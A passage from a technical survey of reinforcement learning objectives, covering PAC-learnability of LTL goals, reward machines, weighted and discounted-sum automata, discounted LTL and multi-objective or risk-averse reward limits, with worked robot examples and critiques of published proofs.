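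The result doesn't extend to policies with unlimited memory. For F G base, a robot could stay at its base for one step, leave and reset, return for two steps, leave and reset, return for three, and so on. The absences and penalties become so rare that its average reward is 1, the same as if it stayed at its base forever. But it leaves infinitely often, so it violates the formula.

Kazemi and colleagues point out that any satisfiable goal φ can be turned into the absolute liveness goal F φ. This changes a safety goal such as G ¬damage considerably, because F G ¬damage only requires that damage eventually stop. A robot that breaks every vase in the building satisfies it if nothing is left to break afterwards.

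### Differences at the start of a run

Suppose two robots go to their base and stay there forever, but one breaks a vase on the way. Under any Markov reward, both have the same limit-average reward, because they make the same transitions from some step onwards. Subramani and colleagues use this to prove that LTL and discounted Markov rewards can express policy orderings that limit-average Markov rewards cannot. Only the careful robot satisfies the LTL formula G ¬damage ("damage never occurs"), and it also gets a higher return under a discounted penalty for breakage.

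A reward machine can make an early event affect the limit-average reward by changing the rewards it gives from then on, as the machine for G ¬damage does. But its memory is finite, and two histories that end in the same machine state get the same limit-average reward if the same continuation follows. With enough states to count 100 steps, the machine can check whether coffee arrived within that time, but it can't rank every earlier delivery above every later one. A discounted reward of 1 for the delivery gives that ranking, and the machine then only needs enough memory to record whether the robot has coffee and whether it has delivered it.

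## Which infinite-horizon goals can be learned from samples

A reward machine with limit-average reward can express every omega-regular goal, but the agent still has to find a good policy by trial and error. For the goal F office, no learning algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a number of trials fixed in advance. The same is true of every LTL goal whose satisfaction can't always be decided within a fixed number of steps.

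### Probably approximately correct learning

A learning algorithm samples N transitions from the environment and outputs a policy. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is at most ε below the best possible value. When the goal is a formula, a policy's value is its probability of satisfying the formula. The algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if it outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability allowed because the samples may be unrepresentative.

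*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) lets N grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. N may also depend on the formula, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. A formula is PAC-learnable if one algorithm meets this standard in every environment and under every labelling function.

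They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is *finitary*, meaning that for some H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. "No damage in the first 100 steps" is finitary, but G ¬damage, F office and G F base are not. The coffee delivery is not finitary either, because the robot can delay it for any number of steps. In the Manna–Pnueli classification, the finitary properties are those that are both safety and guarantee properties.

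### Two buildings that look the same

The proof uses two environments that differ only in where rare transitions lead. Suppose a robot stands in a lobby with a red and a green button, and its goal is F office. In building A, each press of the red button takes it to the office with probability p, and each press of the green button takes it to a sealed storeroom with probability p. Otherwise it stays in the lobby. In building B, the buttons have the opposite effects. Pressing red until the robot leaves the lobby succeeds with probability 1 in building A and 0 in building B.

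1. If no sample shows the robot leaving the lobby, the samples look the same in both buildings, so the algorithm chooses its policy in the same way in both.
2. Under any policy, the robot leaves the lobby eventually with probability 1. The press that takes it out leads to the office in one building and to the storeroom in the other, so the policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1. If ε is below ½, the policy is ε-optimal in at most one of them.
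3. In at least one building, an algorithm that has seen no exit therefore fails with probability at least ½.
4. The algorithm sees no exit in N samples with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. Its overall failure probability in that building is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ, which must not exceed δ. So

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 samples if p = 0.01, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The buildings have three states and two actions whatever p is, so no bound, polynomial or not, can hold for every p if it depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. The proof lets the algorithm sample any state and action, so the difficulty doesn't come from exploration.

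To extend the proof to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a loop that the robot can leave after any number of rounds, where leaving gives a different verdict from staying forever. For G ¬damage, the robot can stay safe for any length of time and then break something, and for F office, it can stay away for any length of time and then arrive. They show that every formula outside the safety class has a violating loop with a satisfying exit, and that every formula outside the guarantee class has a satisfying loop with a violating exit. A formula that isn't finitary is outside at least one of these classes, so it has at least one such loop. Labelling the lobby and the two rooms with the loop and its continuations then creates the same learning problem as F office.

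This step uses only a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula, so it also covers omega-regular goals that LTL can't express, such as "base at every even position". At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved the weaker result that some safety goal is not PAC-learnable.

### Tests of existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested fifteen algorithms on a version of the two-button problem. The algorithms paired each of five ways of turning a formula into rewards with each of three standard learning methods, such as Q-learning. They used five values of p, from 0.1 to 0.001, and 21 values of N, from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training many times and estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best.

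This frequency rose from 0 to 1 as N grew, but the algorithms needed more samples when p was smaller. Results were similar in a second test, where the robot had to reach a goal on a grid with trap cells. Its moves failed with probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and it had up to 150,000 samples.

Yang and colleagues say the number of samples grows exponentially as p falls, but the lower bound they prove grows only in proportion to 1/p. In the two-button test, each value of p was about 3.2 times smaller than the one before, so growth in proportion to 1/p would also multiply the number of samples by a constant factor at each step.

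### Deadlines and discounts

For a task with a deadline or a discounted reward, the choice of button matters less as p falls. The table gives the value of always pressing the right button. The wrong button has value 0 in every case.

| p | Samples needed for F office (δ = 0.1) | F office | Office within 100 steps | Discounted reward for arriving, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 161 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
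| 0.001 | 1,609 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.09 |
| 0.000001 | 1.6 million | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.001, either button is good enough for the deadline and for the discounted reward, so the learner doesn't need to learn which is right. But for F office, the wrong button leaves the robot with no chance of reaching the office, however small p is.

Discounted reward is PAC-learnable because the learner can ignore rewards after a certain step and bound the resulting error. This bound depends only on γ, the largest reward and the cut-off step, so the same cut-off works in every environment. But the guarantee applies only to the discounted reward, not to the original goal. A policy can be nearly optimal for the discounted reward even if it presses the wrong button for ever and never reaches the office.

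### Computably continuous objectives

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) extends the cut-off argument to any objective that assigns a bounded number to each infinite run. An objective is *uniformly continuous* if for every ε > 0 there is an H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. The paper proves that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, under a definition that still requires a bound on N but no longer requires it to be polynomial.

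The proof replaces everything after step H with a fixed continuation, so that each run's value depends only on its first H steps. It then treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state, pays the whole value at step H, and applies a known learning algorithm for tasks of fixed length. If the cut changes no run's value by more than ε/3, a policy within ε/3 of the best for the shortened task is within ε of the best for the original one. (The published proof allows ε/2 for each, which gives a total error of up to 3ε/2, but a longer H repairs this.)

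The number of histories grows exponentially with H, so the construction shows that learning is possible but is not a practical method. A much better method exists for a discounted reward machine, because the environment and the machine together form an ordinary Markov decision process, for which there are polynomial PAC algorithms.

The construction also requires H, which the learner can compute if the objective is *computable*, meaning that a program can read a run step by step and calculate the run's value to any required accuracy. Such a program must output each approximation after reading finitely many steps, so a computable objective is always uniformly continuous. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that three objectives from the literature are PAC-learnable: discounted reward machines, the two-discount reward of Bozkurt and others, and a version of LTL in which each temporal operator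 expires after a random time.

The result for the two-discount reward is consistent with the 2021 theorem, even though that reward is meant to make the agent satisfy an LTL formula. The learner finds a policy that is nearly optimal for the discount factors the designer chose, but that policy may do badly at satisfying the formula if the factors aren't close enough to 1.

The two theorems agree about formulas. A formula's value on a run is 0 or 1, so two values that differ by less than 1 are equal, and the formula is uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary. For other objectives, continuity is sufficient but not necessary for learnability. For example, "eventually press the button", where the label depends only on the robot's own action, isn't continuous, but a policy that presses the button immediately is optimal in every environment and needs no samples.

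### Knowing something about the environment

The two-button proof fails if the learner knows a lower limit on p. If p is at least 0.001, for example, a learner that presses one button 2,302 times has at least a 0.9 probability of seeing where it leads. Several algorithms rely on knowledge of this kind.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the *ε-recurrence time*, T. This is the number of steps within which a run has probability at least 1 − ε of entering the set of states that it will never leave and visiting each of them twice, even under the slowest stationary deterministic policy. In the two-button problem with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000 steps, and the robot spends nearly all of them in the lobby.

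Given T, their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Build a model of the environment from the samples so far. Treat any state-action pair with fewer than k samples as if it led to certain success.
2. Compute the best policy in this model and follow it for T steps in the real environment.
3. Stop when the policy can reach only well-sampled pairs within T steps.

The optimism in step 1 makes the agent try unfamiliar actions until it has enough data about them. The final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of samples is proportional to |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

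These bounds are polynomial but large. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells while avoiding a trap. The grid and automaton had 12 combined states, with four actions and a T of 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues saw no run that ended with a suboptimal policy. On another small problem, they found that far fewer samples were usually enough.

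A designer is unlikely to know T exactly. Perez and colleagues also give an upper bound on T in terms of the smallest nonzero transition probability, but this bound grows exponentially with the number of states. For their grid, where that probability is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps, while T is 19.

Another option is an algorithm that returns an error bound with its policy. The algorithm in Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) does this within a given time budget. The bound can be 1, in which case it gives the designer no information.

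### Guarantees without a known stopping point

An algorithm can eventually find an optimal policy without being given the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows how to do this for every omega-regular goal by solving a series of discounted problems. Le and colleagues set the permitted failure probability at stage k to 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage onwards every policy the algorithm produces is exactly optimal.

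This is compatible with the 2021 theorem because p is fixed in any one building. The robot will eventually see where the buttons lead, but the learner can't predict how long that will take.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of guarantee without translating the goal into discounted or average rewards. It covers goals of the form "eventually reach one of these states". At stage k, the algorithm uses 2⁻ᵏ as a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, as the permitted error and as the permitted failure probability. The lower bound is wrong at first but becomes correct at some stage. Later, the permitted error falls below the gap between the best stationary deterministic policy and the best suboptimal one, so every policy within that error is optimal.

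Le and colleagues' theorem already gives exactly optimal policies from some stage onwards, though the 2026 paper says they prove only that the policies' values approach the optimum. The 2026 paper's new contributions are to relate this stage to properties of the environment and to test an implementation.

The worst-case estimate of the stage at which policies become optimal is very high. On a grid with 108 cells and four actions, where every transition probability is a multiple of 1/10, the lower bound on the gap is about 2⁻³⁹⁵⁰. This bound guarantees optimal policies only from about stage 3,950, and the computation doubles with each stage.

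In practice, the implementation needed far fewer stages. On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the learned policy's success probability typically settled at stage 2. The theorem doesn't explain this, because at stage 2 the algorithm still assumes that no transition probability is below ¼. Some of the benchmarks may also be easy. In one, the best possible success probability is 0, so every policy is optimal. In another, the agent settled on an optimal policy at stage 2, but the algorithm couldn't confirm it was optimal until much later, because its upper and lower bounds on the success probability only began to converge around stage 16.

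Majumdar and others (2025) instead limit regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that a regret-free algorithm may still produce suboptimal policies infinitely often. For example, suppose an agent uses a bad policy only in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It does so 100 times in the first 10,000 episodes, and its average shortfall per episode approaches zero even though it never stops returning to the bad policy.

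The 2021 theorem also limits regret bounds. Suppose an algorithm's average shortfall had a bound that approached zero at a known rate in every environment, with episodes of known length. Running it for enough episodes and picking one of its policies at random would then give a PAC guarantee. The theorem rules this out for goals that aren't finitary, so any such bound for those goals must depend on something about the environment.

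## Quantitative temporal logics and weighted automata

Subramani and colleagues show that Markov rewards can express policy orderings that LTL cannot. Their argument uses the fact that a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces a single run, which either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't, so the policy's probability of success is 0 or 1. Suppose three robots follow such policies, and one reaches the office at t = 5, another at t = 20 and the third never does. Any LTL formula must then give at least two of them the same probability, whereas a reward of 1 for entering the office, with γ = 0.9, gives them returns of 0.59, 0.12 and 0.

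Attaching numbers to a finite list of formulas, such as "office within 10 steps" and "office within 30 steps", gives only finitely many scores, so it can't rank every earlier arrival at the office above every later one. Weighted automata and quantitative logics instead assign a number directly to each trace.

### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton is a finite automaton in which every transition has a number, called its weight. Reading a trace produces a sequence of weights, and a *value function* turns the sequence into one number. In *Quantitative Languages*, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Laurent Doyen and Thomas Henzinger study several value functions for infinite traces. The table applies them to a one-state automaton that gives weight 1 to steps labelled base and 0 to all others. On trace A, the robot is at its base at every tenth step, starting at t = 0. On trace B, it spends the first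 20 steps there and never returns.

| Value function | Meaning | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | largest weight | 1 | 1 |
| Limit superior | largest weight that occurs infinitely often | 1 | 0 |
| Limit inferior | smallest weight that occurs infinitely often | 0 | 0 |
| Limit average | long-run average weight | 0.1 | 0 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + … | 10.5 | 18.2 |

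On finite traces, the weights can also be summed. A limit-superior automaton with weights 0 and 1 is a Büchi automaton, because its value is 1 exactly when weight 1 occurs infinitely often. The limit average suits reliability requirements. *Quantitative Languages* notes that it gives the long-run rate of damage if steps with damage have weight 1 and all other steps have weight 0.

A nondeterministic automaton can have several runs on one trace, and its value is then the highest value of any run. (Some authors take the lowest, which makes no difference once all the signs are reversed.)

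A reward machine with constant outputs is a weighted automaton whose weights are the rewards, with a loop of weight 0 added to each terminal state. The discounted sum of the weights is the robot's discounted return. The automaton is deterministic because the machine never has more than one possible next state. Conversely, every deterministic discounted-sum automaton is a reward machine of this kind.

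A designer may want to turn the number back into a yes-or-no task, such as "earn more than 0.5". *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) proves that the traces above a threshold don't always form an omega-regular set, even for deterministic discounted-sum and limit-average automata. They do if no trace has a value close to the threshold. For example, suppose the robot earns 1 on first reaching the office and γ = 0.99. Arriving at step 68 earns 0.505 and arriving at step 69 earns 0.4998, so "more than 0.5" means "office within 68 steps".

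### The better of two scores

Suppose one reward machine gives a reward of 1 for each coffee delivery, another gives 1 for each mail delivery, and the designer wants to score the robot by the larger of the two discounted totals. A nondeterministic automaton can choose either machine at the start, and its value is the larger total. A single reward machine has to keep track of which total is larger so far.

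With γ = ½, three states are enough: "level", "coffee ahead" and "mail ahead". If the robot's coffee total first exceeds its mail total at step t, the lead is 2⁻ᵗ. Delivering mail at every later step would add 2⁻ᵗ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵗ⁻² + … = 2⁻ᵗ to the mail total, which is only enough to tie.

With γ = 0.9, no reward machine can do it:

1. Let g be coffee's lead after t steps, divided by γᵗ. The next step changes g to (g + d)/0.9, where d is 1 for coffee alone, −1 for mail alone and 0 otherwise.
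2. A delivery of coffee and then one of mail give g = 10/9 and then 10/81. By continuing to deliver whichever is behind, the robot keeps g between −10 and 10, but its denominator grows at every step. So g takes infinitely many values.
3. While g is in this range, either total can still win. If only coffee follows, the final score is coffee's total, and if only mail follows, it is mail's. The difference between what the machine pays in these two cases, divided by γᵗ, must therefore equal g.
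4. That difference depends only on the machine's current state, so each value of g needs its own state.

Boker and Henzinger (2014) prove in *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* that if the discount factor γ is 1/n for a whole number n above 1, every discounted-sum automaton with a transition for every state and letter has a deterministic equivalent. They also show that for every other rational γ between 0 and 1, including common choices in reinforcement learning such as 0.9 and 0.99, some discounted-sum automaton has no deterministic equivalent.

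A deterministic automaton can still approximate any discounted-sum automaton arbitrarily closely, because late weights contribute little. Limit-average and sum automata don't generally have such approximations. In *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable*, Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025) solve a long-standing open problem by proving that an algorithm can decide whether a given sum automaton has a deterministic equivalent. *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (2026) bounds the complexity of this problem.

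### Comparing two automata

A designer who simplifies a reward machine may want to check that the new machine never pays more in total than the old one. For deterministic discounted-sum automata with the same γ, an algorithm can check this in polynomial time. For nondeterministic automata, the answer depends on the value function:

| Nondeterministic automaton | Does some trace have a value of at least v? | Is one automaton's value never above another's? |
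|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 1/n | decidable | decidable |
| Discounted sum, other γ | decidable | open |
| Limit average | decidable | undecidable |
| Sum, on finite traces | decidable | undecidable |

*Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (2023) proves that several related questions, including whether two automata are equivalent, are PSPACE-hard even when γ = 1/n for a whole number n.

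*The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2025) connects the open case to a problem about sequences of rewards. Given γ, two possible rewards and a target t, the problem is to decide whether some infinite sequence of these rewards has a discounted sum of exactly t. For each sequence, let x be its discounted sum minus t. An automaton that chooses at the start between scoring x and scoring −x has the value |x|, which is above 0 on every trace exactly when no sequence has the discounted sum t. An algorithm for comparing an automaton's value with a constant would therefore solve the target problem.

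They solve it for γ ≥ ½ and for γ = 1/n, but not for other values such as 2/5. A high γ doesn't make the comparison problem easier, though, because an automaton can output 0 on six of every seven steps, which makes γ = 0.9 act like 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. The puzzle also applies directly to reward machines, since it is the question of whether a one-state machine's total reward can be exactly t. For finite traces, Boker, Henzinger and Otop show that this question is decidable for every deterministic discounted-sum automaton.

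### Formulas with values between 0 and 1

Quantitative logics keep the formulas of LTL but give them numerical values. In LTL[F], the value of ¬φ is 1 minus the value of φ, ∧ takes the smaller of two values, and ∨ takes the larger. F φ has the highest value that φ takes from now on. The F in the logic's name stands for a set of extra functions, not for the operator F ("eventually"). One such function is the average, written ⊕. The formula F office ⊕ G ¬damage has the value 1 if the robot reaches the office and breaks nothing, ½ if it manages only one of these, and 0 if it manages neither.

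LTL[F] can therefore rank three deterministic policies strictly. But if every label is either true or false, each formula can take only finitely many values, because each operator produces only finitely many values from finitely many inputs.

*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) removes this limit by making values depend on waiting time. It uses a discounting function η that decreases strictly towards 0, such as η(i) = 0.9ⁱ or η(i) = 1/(i + 1). The value of F_η φ is the maximum, over all i ≥ 0, of η(i) times the value of φ i steps from now. The logic also keeps the ordinary LTL operators.

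"Coffee soon, and better sooner" becomes F_η coffee. Consider these two traces, with empty label sets from then on:

- Early: {base}, {coffee}, {base}, {}, {office}
- Late: {base}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}

| Formula | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| F coffee | 1 | 1 |
| F_η coffee, η(i) = 0.9ⁱ | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| F_η coffee, η(i) = 1/(i + 1) | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| F_η (coffee ∧ F_η office), η(i) = 0.9ⁱ | 0.66 | 0.43 |

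In the last row, the office comes three steps after the coffee on both traces, so F_η office has the value 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 at the coffee machine. The two values in the row are this number multiplied by 0.9 and by 0.9⁵.

These values don't accumulate. If the robot visits the coffee machine again at step 2 of the early trace, the value of F_η coffee stays at 0.9, while the discounted sum of a reward of 1 per visit rises from 0.9 to 1.71.

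Some discounted formulas describe tasks that no Büchi automaton can recognise. The value of G F_η base depends on the longest wait for the next visit to the base and is above 0 exactly when the waits are bounded. A robot whose absences last 1 step, then 2, then 3 and so on satisfies G F base, but its value for G F_η base is 0. Almagor and colleagues point out that the traces with a positive value do not form an omega-regular set.

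Even so, an algorithm can decide whether every run of a given finite system has a value of at least v, a problem known as model checking. For example, if v = 0.5 and η(i) = 0.9ⁱ, coffee that arrives more than six steps away cannot raise the value of F_η coffee to 0.5, so the algorithm only has to look six steps ahead. With exponential discounting, model checking is in PSPACE, as it is for LTL.

### Why averages make model checking undecidable

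Model checking LTL with the average operator is also in PSPACE, but Almagor and colleagues prove that adding even one discounting function makes it undecidable.

Suppose a trace has i steps with the label a, followed by j steps with the label b. One discounted formula, A, has the value η(i), and another, B, has the value η(j). The formula

(A ⊕ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ⊕ B)

then has the value ½ − |η(i) − η(j)|/2, which equals ½ exactly when i = j. With η(i) = 0.9ⁱ, its value is 0.5 for i = j = 3 and about 0.46 for i = 3 and j = 4. A formula can thus test whether two counts are equal, which is enough to describe the run of a two-counter program, and the halting problem does the rest.

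Multiplying a value by a constant does not cause this problem. Approximation is also easier. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) adds a class of quality operators to discounted LTL and constructs, for every ε, an automaton whose value on each trace is at most ε below the formula's value.

### Discounted LTL in reinforcement learning

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) discounts every temporal operator, including "next", by a factor below 1. A policy's value is the formula's expected value. With a factor of 0.99, nothing after step 230 can change a formula's value by more than 0.1, so a learner can ignore later steps. Discounted LTL is therefore PAC-learnable, unlike LTL.

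If all the operators in a formula share one factor λ, a reward machine with discount λ pays exactly the formula's value. For F_λ office, the machine pays 0 until the robot reaches the office and 1 − λ at every step from then on. Arriving at step n earns

(1 − λ)(λⁿ + λⁿ⁺¹ + …) = λⁿ

This is the same as a single discounted reward of 1 on arrival, so the formula can give a higher value to a fast, risky plan than to a slow, certain one.

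For φ ∨ ψ, the machine's total reward has to be the larger of the totals for φ and ψ. This was impossible for coffee and mail with γ = 0.9, but it is possible here because, within any loop of states, the machines for φ and ψ each give the same reward at every step, either 0 or 1 − λ. Once both machines have settled into loops, either their totals stay equal or finitely many steps determine which total will be larger.

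Formulas with several factors can require unlimited memory. Suppose a robot waits a random time for a lift to the office and can later return to its base for good. The designer wants it to start a long stay at the office soon, but also to get back to its base soon:

F_0.9 G_0.99 office ∧ F_0.99 base

The value of this formula is the smaller of its two parts, so the robot should balance them. A long wait for the lift lowers the first part more than the second, so the robot should stay longer at the office to compensate. The best stay is about 74 steps after a wait of 1 step, 127 after a wait of 10 and 475 after a wait of 50. The robot therefore has to remember how long it waited, and the wait has no upper limit.

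Therefore, no discounted reward machine can give a return equal to this formula's value, because a discounted reward machine in a finite environment always has an optimal policy with finite memory. Alur and colleagues list computing optimal policies for such formulas as an open problem, even when the transition probabilities are known.

### Reward monitors for finite traces

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses quantitative formulas to give the agent more frequent feedback. The labels have values from 0 to 1, and the formulas use the operators of LTLf. A monitor stores numbers in registers, such as the highest or lowest value of a subformula so far. At each step, it outputs a reward equal to the formula's current value multiplied by a weight. If the agent violates a safety formula, the reward is fixed at 0 or at a penalty for the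 rest of the episode.

In one test, an agent balances a pole on a cart. The label "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and decreases linearly to 0 as the pole tilts to 0.209 radians. The designer defines these labels by hand.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared their quantitative monitors with true-or-false monitors and hand-written rewards in twelve standard environments, measuring average task completion over training. The quantitative monitor scored higher than the true-or-false one in eleven environments, by margins from less than 1 percentage point to 90 points. They say that it always matches or beats the true-or-false monitor, but in Frozen Lake, a small grid world, it scored 59% and the true-or-false monitor scored 62%. It scored clearly higher than the hand-written rewards in only two environments. The measure may also favour the quantitative monitor, because task completion for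 the pole is the average of the same two numerical labels that the monitor uses to compute its rewards.

The paper's definition of the learner's state omits the monitor's registers, although the reward depends on them. It includes only the environment's state and the monitor's state, and the paper claims that a policy on these pairs is enough. For "always balanced", the monitor outputs the lowest balance so far as the reward, so two histories that end in the same pair can receive different rewards. The reward is Markov only if the state also includes the registers, which can take infinitely many values.

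Giving the formula's current value as a reward at every step can also rank two runs in the opposite order from the formula. Suppose the label "near" measures closeness to the office from 0 to 1, and the formula is F near, whose value is the highest value of "near" so far. Over 20 steps, a robot that starts at 0.8 and stays there collects a total reward of 16. A robot that stays at 0 for nine steps and then reaches the office collects only 11, although its final formula value is 1 and the first robot's is 0.8.

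### Preference or degree of satisfaction

Almagor and colleagues describe their values as measures of a system's quality. For model checking, the exact numbers hardly matter, because the algorithm only compares the worst run with a threshold. Squaring all the final values and the threshold, for example, doesn't change the answer.

In reinforcement learning the exact values matter more, because the agent maximises their expectation. Suppose one policy always ends with "near" at 0.5, while another ends at 0.9 or 0 with equal probability. The expected values are 0.5 and 0.45, so the safe policy ranks higher. If the designer had defined the label as the square of this closeness, the expected values would be 0.25 and 0.405, and the gamble would rank higher, even though both labels order individual positions the same way. Degrees of satisfaction therefore express a preference about risk only if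 the designer chose the scale with risk in mind. A label that decreases linearly with the angle of a pole is no evidence that the designer did so.

The operators' definitions also affect how runs are ranked. Since ∧ takes the smaller value, a run that scores 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for speed gets the same value as one that scores 0.3 for both. Alur and colleagues give an example with two conflicting demands, which for the robot would be "never leave the base" and "leave the base soon". As an ordinary LTL formula, G base ∧ F ¬base is false on every trace. With both operators discounted by 0.99, its value peaks at about ½ when the robot leaves after 69 steps, so a learner would treat that as the best way to carry out the instruction.

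## Objectives about the distribution of outcomes

Markov rewards, reward machines and LTL formulas all give each run ξ a number f(ξ), which is the discounted return or, for a formula, 1 or 0. A policy's value is the expectation J(π) = E[f(ξ)], so it is linear in the probabilities of the runs. If a robot follows one policy on half of its runs and another on the other half, the value of this mixture is the average of the two policies' values. A mixture of policies therefore never has a higher value than the best policy in it. But a designer may care about the probabilities themselves, for example when a robot should divide its work fairly between two offices.

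### Ranking policies by several rewards

A multi-objective task consists of k Markov rewards R₁, …, Rₖ, with values J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π), and a rule that ranks policies by these values. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward produces this ranking, some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ does too. The theorem resembles John Harsanyi's 1955 result on combining the preferences of several people into one.

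The proof uses the occupancy measure ρ. A policy's value under a reward R is R · ρ, and two policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ must tie. R · ρ can therefore change only when some Rᵢ · ρ changes, and linear algebra then makes R · ρ a weighted sum of the Rᵢ · ρ plus a constant. (The published proof says that the occupancy measures form an open set, which is false if policies may be deterministic. It needs only one interior point, though, and a policy that gives every action a positive probability supplies one.)

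With two rewards, one can plot each policy as a point (J₁, J₂). Policies that tie under a weighted sum lie on parallel straight lines, which rules out most other ways of combining the rewards:

| Objective | How it ranks policies | When a single Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | by J₁, with J₂ to break ties | R₂ ranks policies as R₁ does, or in reverse, or one of the two rewards ties all policies |
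| Worst case | by the smaller of J₁ and J₂ | one of the values is never above the other |
| Constraint | by J₁ up to a bound c, then by J₂ | J₁ never exceeds c or never falls below it, or both rewards rank policies the same way |
| Thresholds | by how many of the bounds J₁ ≥ c₁ and J₂ ≥ c₂ hold | each bound holds for all policies or for none |

(For the worst case, a single reward is also enough if both rewards rank policies the same way, an exception that the paper omits.)

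Suppose a robot visits either the east or the west office at each step, and each office has its own reward of 1 per visit. With γ = 0.9, always going east gives the values (10, 0), always going west gives (0, 10), and tossing a coin at each step gives (5, 5). The worst-case objective ranks coin-tossing first. A weighted sum gives coin-tossing 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is the average of the other two policies' scores, 10w₁ and 10w₂, so no choice of weights ranks it above both.

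The best policy for the worst-case objective doesn't need memory. The values depend only on ρ, and for every policy with memory there is a stationary policy, possibly randomised, with the same ρ. This contradicts Skalse and Abate's explanation of the worst-case result, which is that the best policy may have to remember how much of each reward it has earned.

The theorem uses the ranking test. Under the optimality test, the weighted sum R₁ + wR₂ is enough for a lexicographic objective in a known environment. There are finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so the sum ranks them all correctly if w is small enough, and one of them is optimal.

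A reward can fail to express a constraint even on the optimality test. Suppose a robot chooses once between a shortcut, which is worth 10 in deliveries and breaks one vase on average, and a long way, which is worth 6 and breaks nothing. The designer allows an average of 0.25 broken vases, so the robot should take the shortcut with probability 0.25, for an average value of 7. A penalty of λ per vase makes the shortcut worth 10 − λ. The optimal policy then always takes the shortcut if λ is below 4 and never takes it if λ is above 4. If λ is 4, all policies tie, including those that break too many vases.

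### Risk-averse utilities

A single reward can also be hard to combine with an attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a sure reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, 5.5, but many people would take the sure 5. Economists model this with a concave utility function, such as the square root. The sure reward then has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of √11 / 2 ≈ 1.66.

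If this choice is the whole task, the designer can write √5 and √11 into the reward table. But when rewards add up, the right choice depends on past earnings, which the robot's position doesn't record. Ignoring discounting, suppose the robot has already earned 100. The sure reward now gives √105 ≈ 10.247 and the gamble averages (√111 + √100) / 2 ≈ 10.268, so the robot should gamble.

A second theorem by Skalse and Abate covers all such utilities. Suppose γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same way. Then the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. The argument can be put briefly:

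1. Take the state-action pairs with the highest and the lowest reward under R₁. If γ ≥ 0.5, every number from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) is a sum of distinct powers of γ. (For γ = 0.5, this is binary notation.) So a sequence that uses only these two pairs can have any return between the lowest and the highest possible.
2. One such sequence therefore ties with repeating any third pair for ever.
3. R₂ must produce the same tie, so its reward for the third pair lies at the same relative position between its rewards for the first two.

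A Markov reward's returns therefore cannot equal the square root, logarithm, exponential utility or quadratic utility of another reward's returns, unless the other reward's returns are all the same.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs γ ≥ 0.5, but it does need some lower limit on γ. With γ = 0.1, giving three actions rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1 ranks all sequences of actions exactly as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 do, because the first difference between two sequences always outweighs everything after it. Yet neither return is a multiple of the other plus a constant. Practical discount factors are nearly always at least 0.9, so the open question hardly matters.

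The theorem also covers sequences that cannot occur in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate point out an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where each state can be reached in only one way. The state then determines how much reward the robot has earned, so a Markov reward can express any function of the total.

### At least one half

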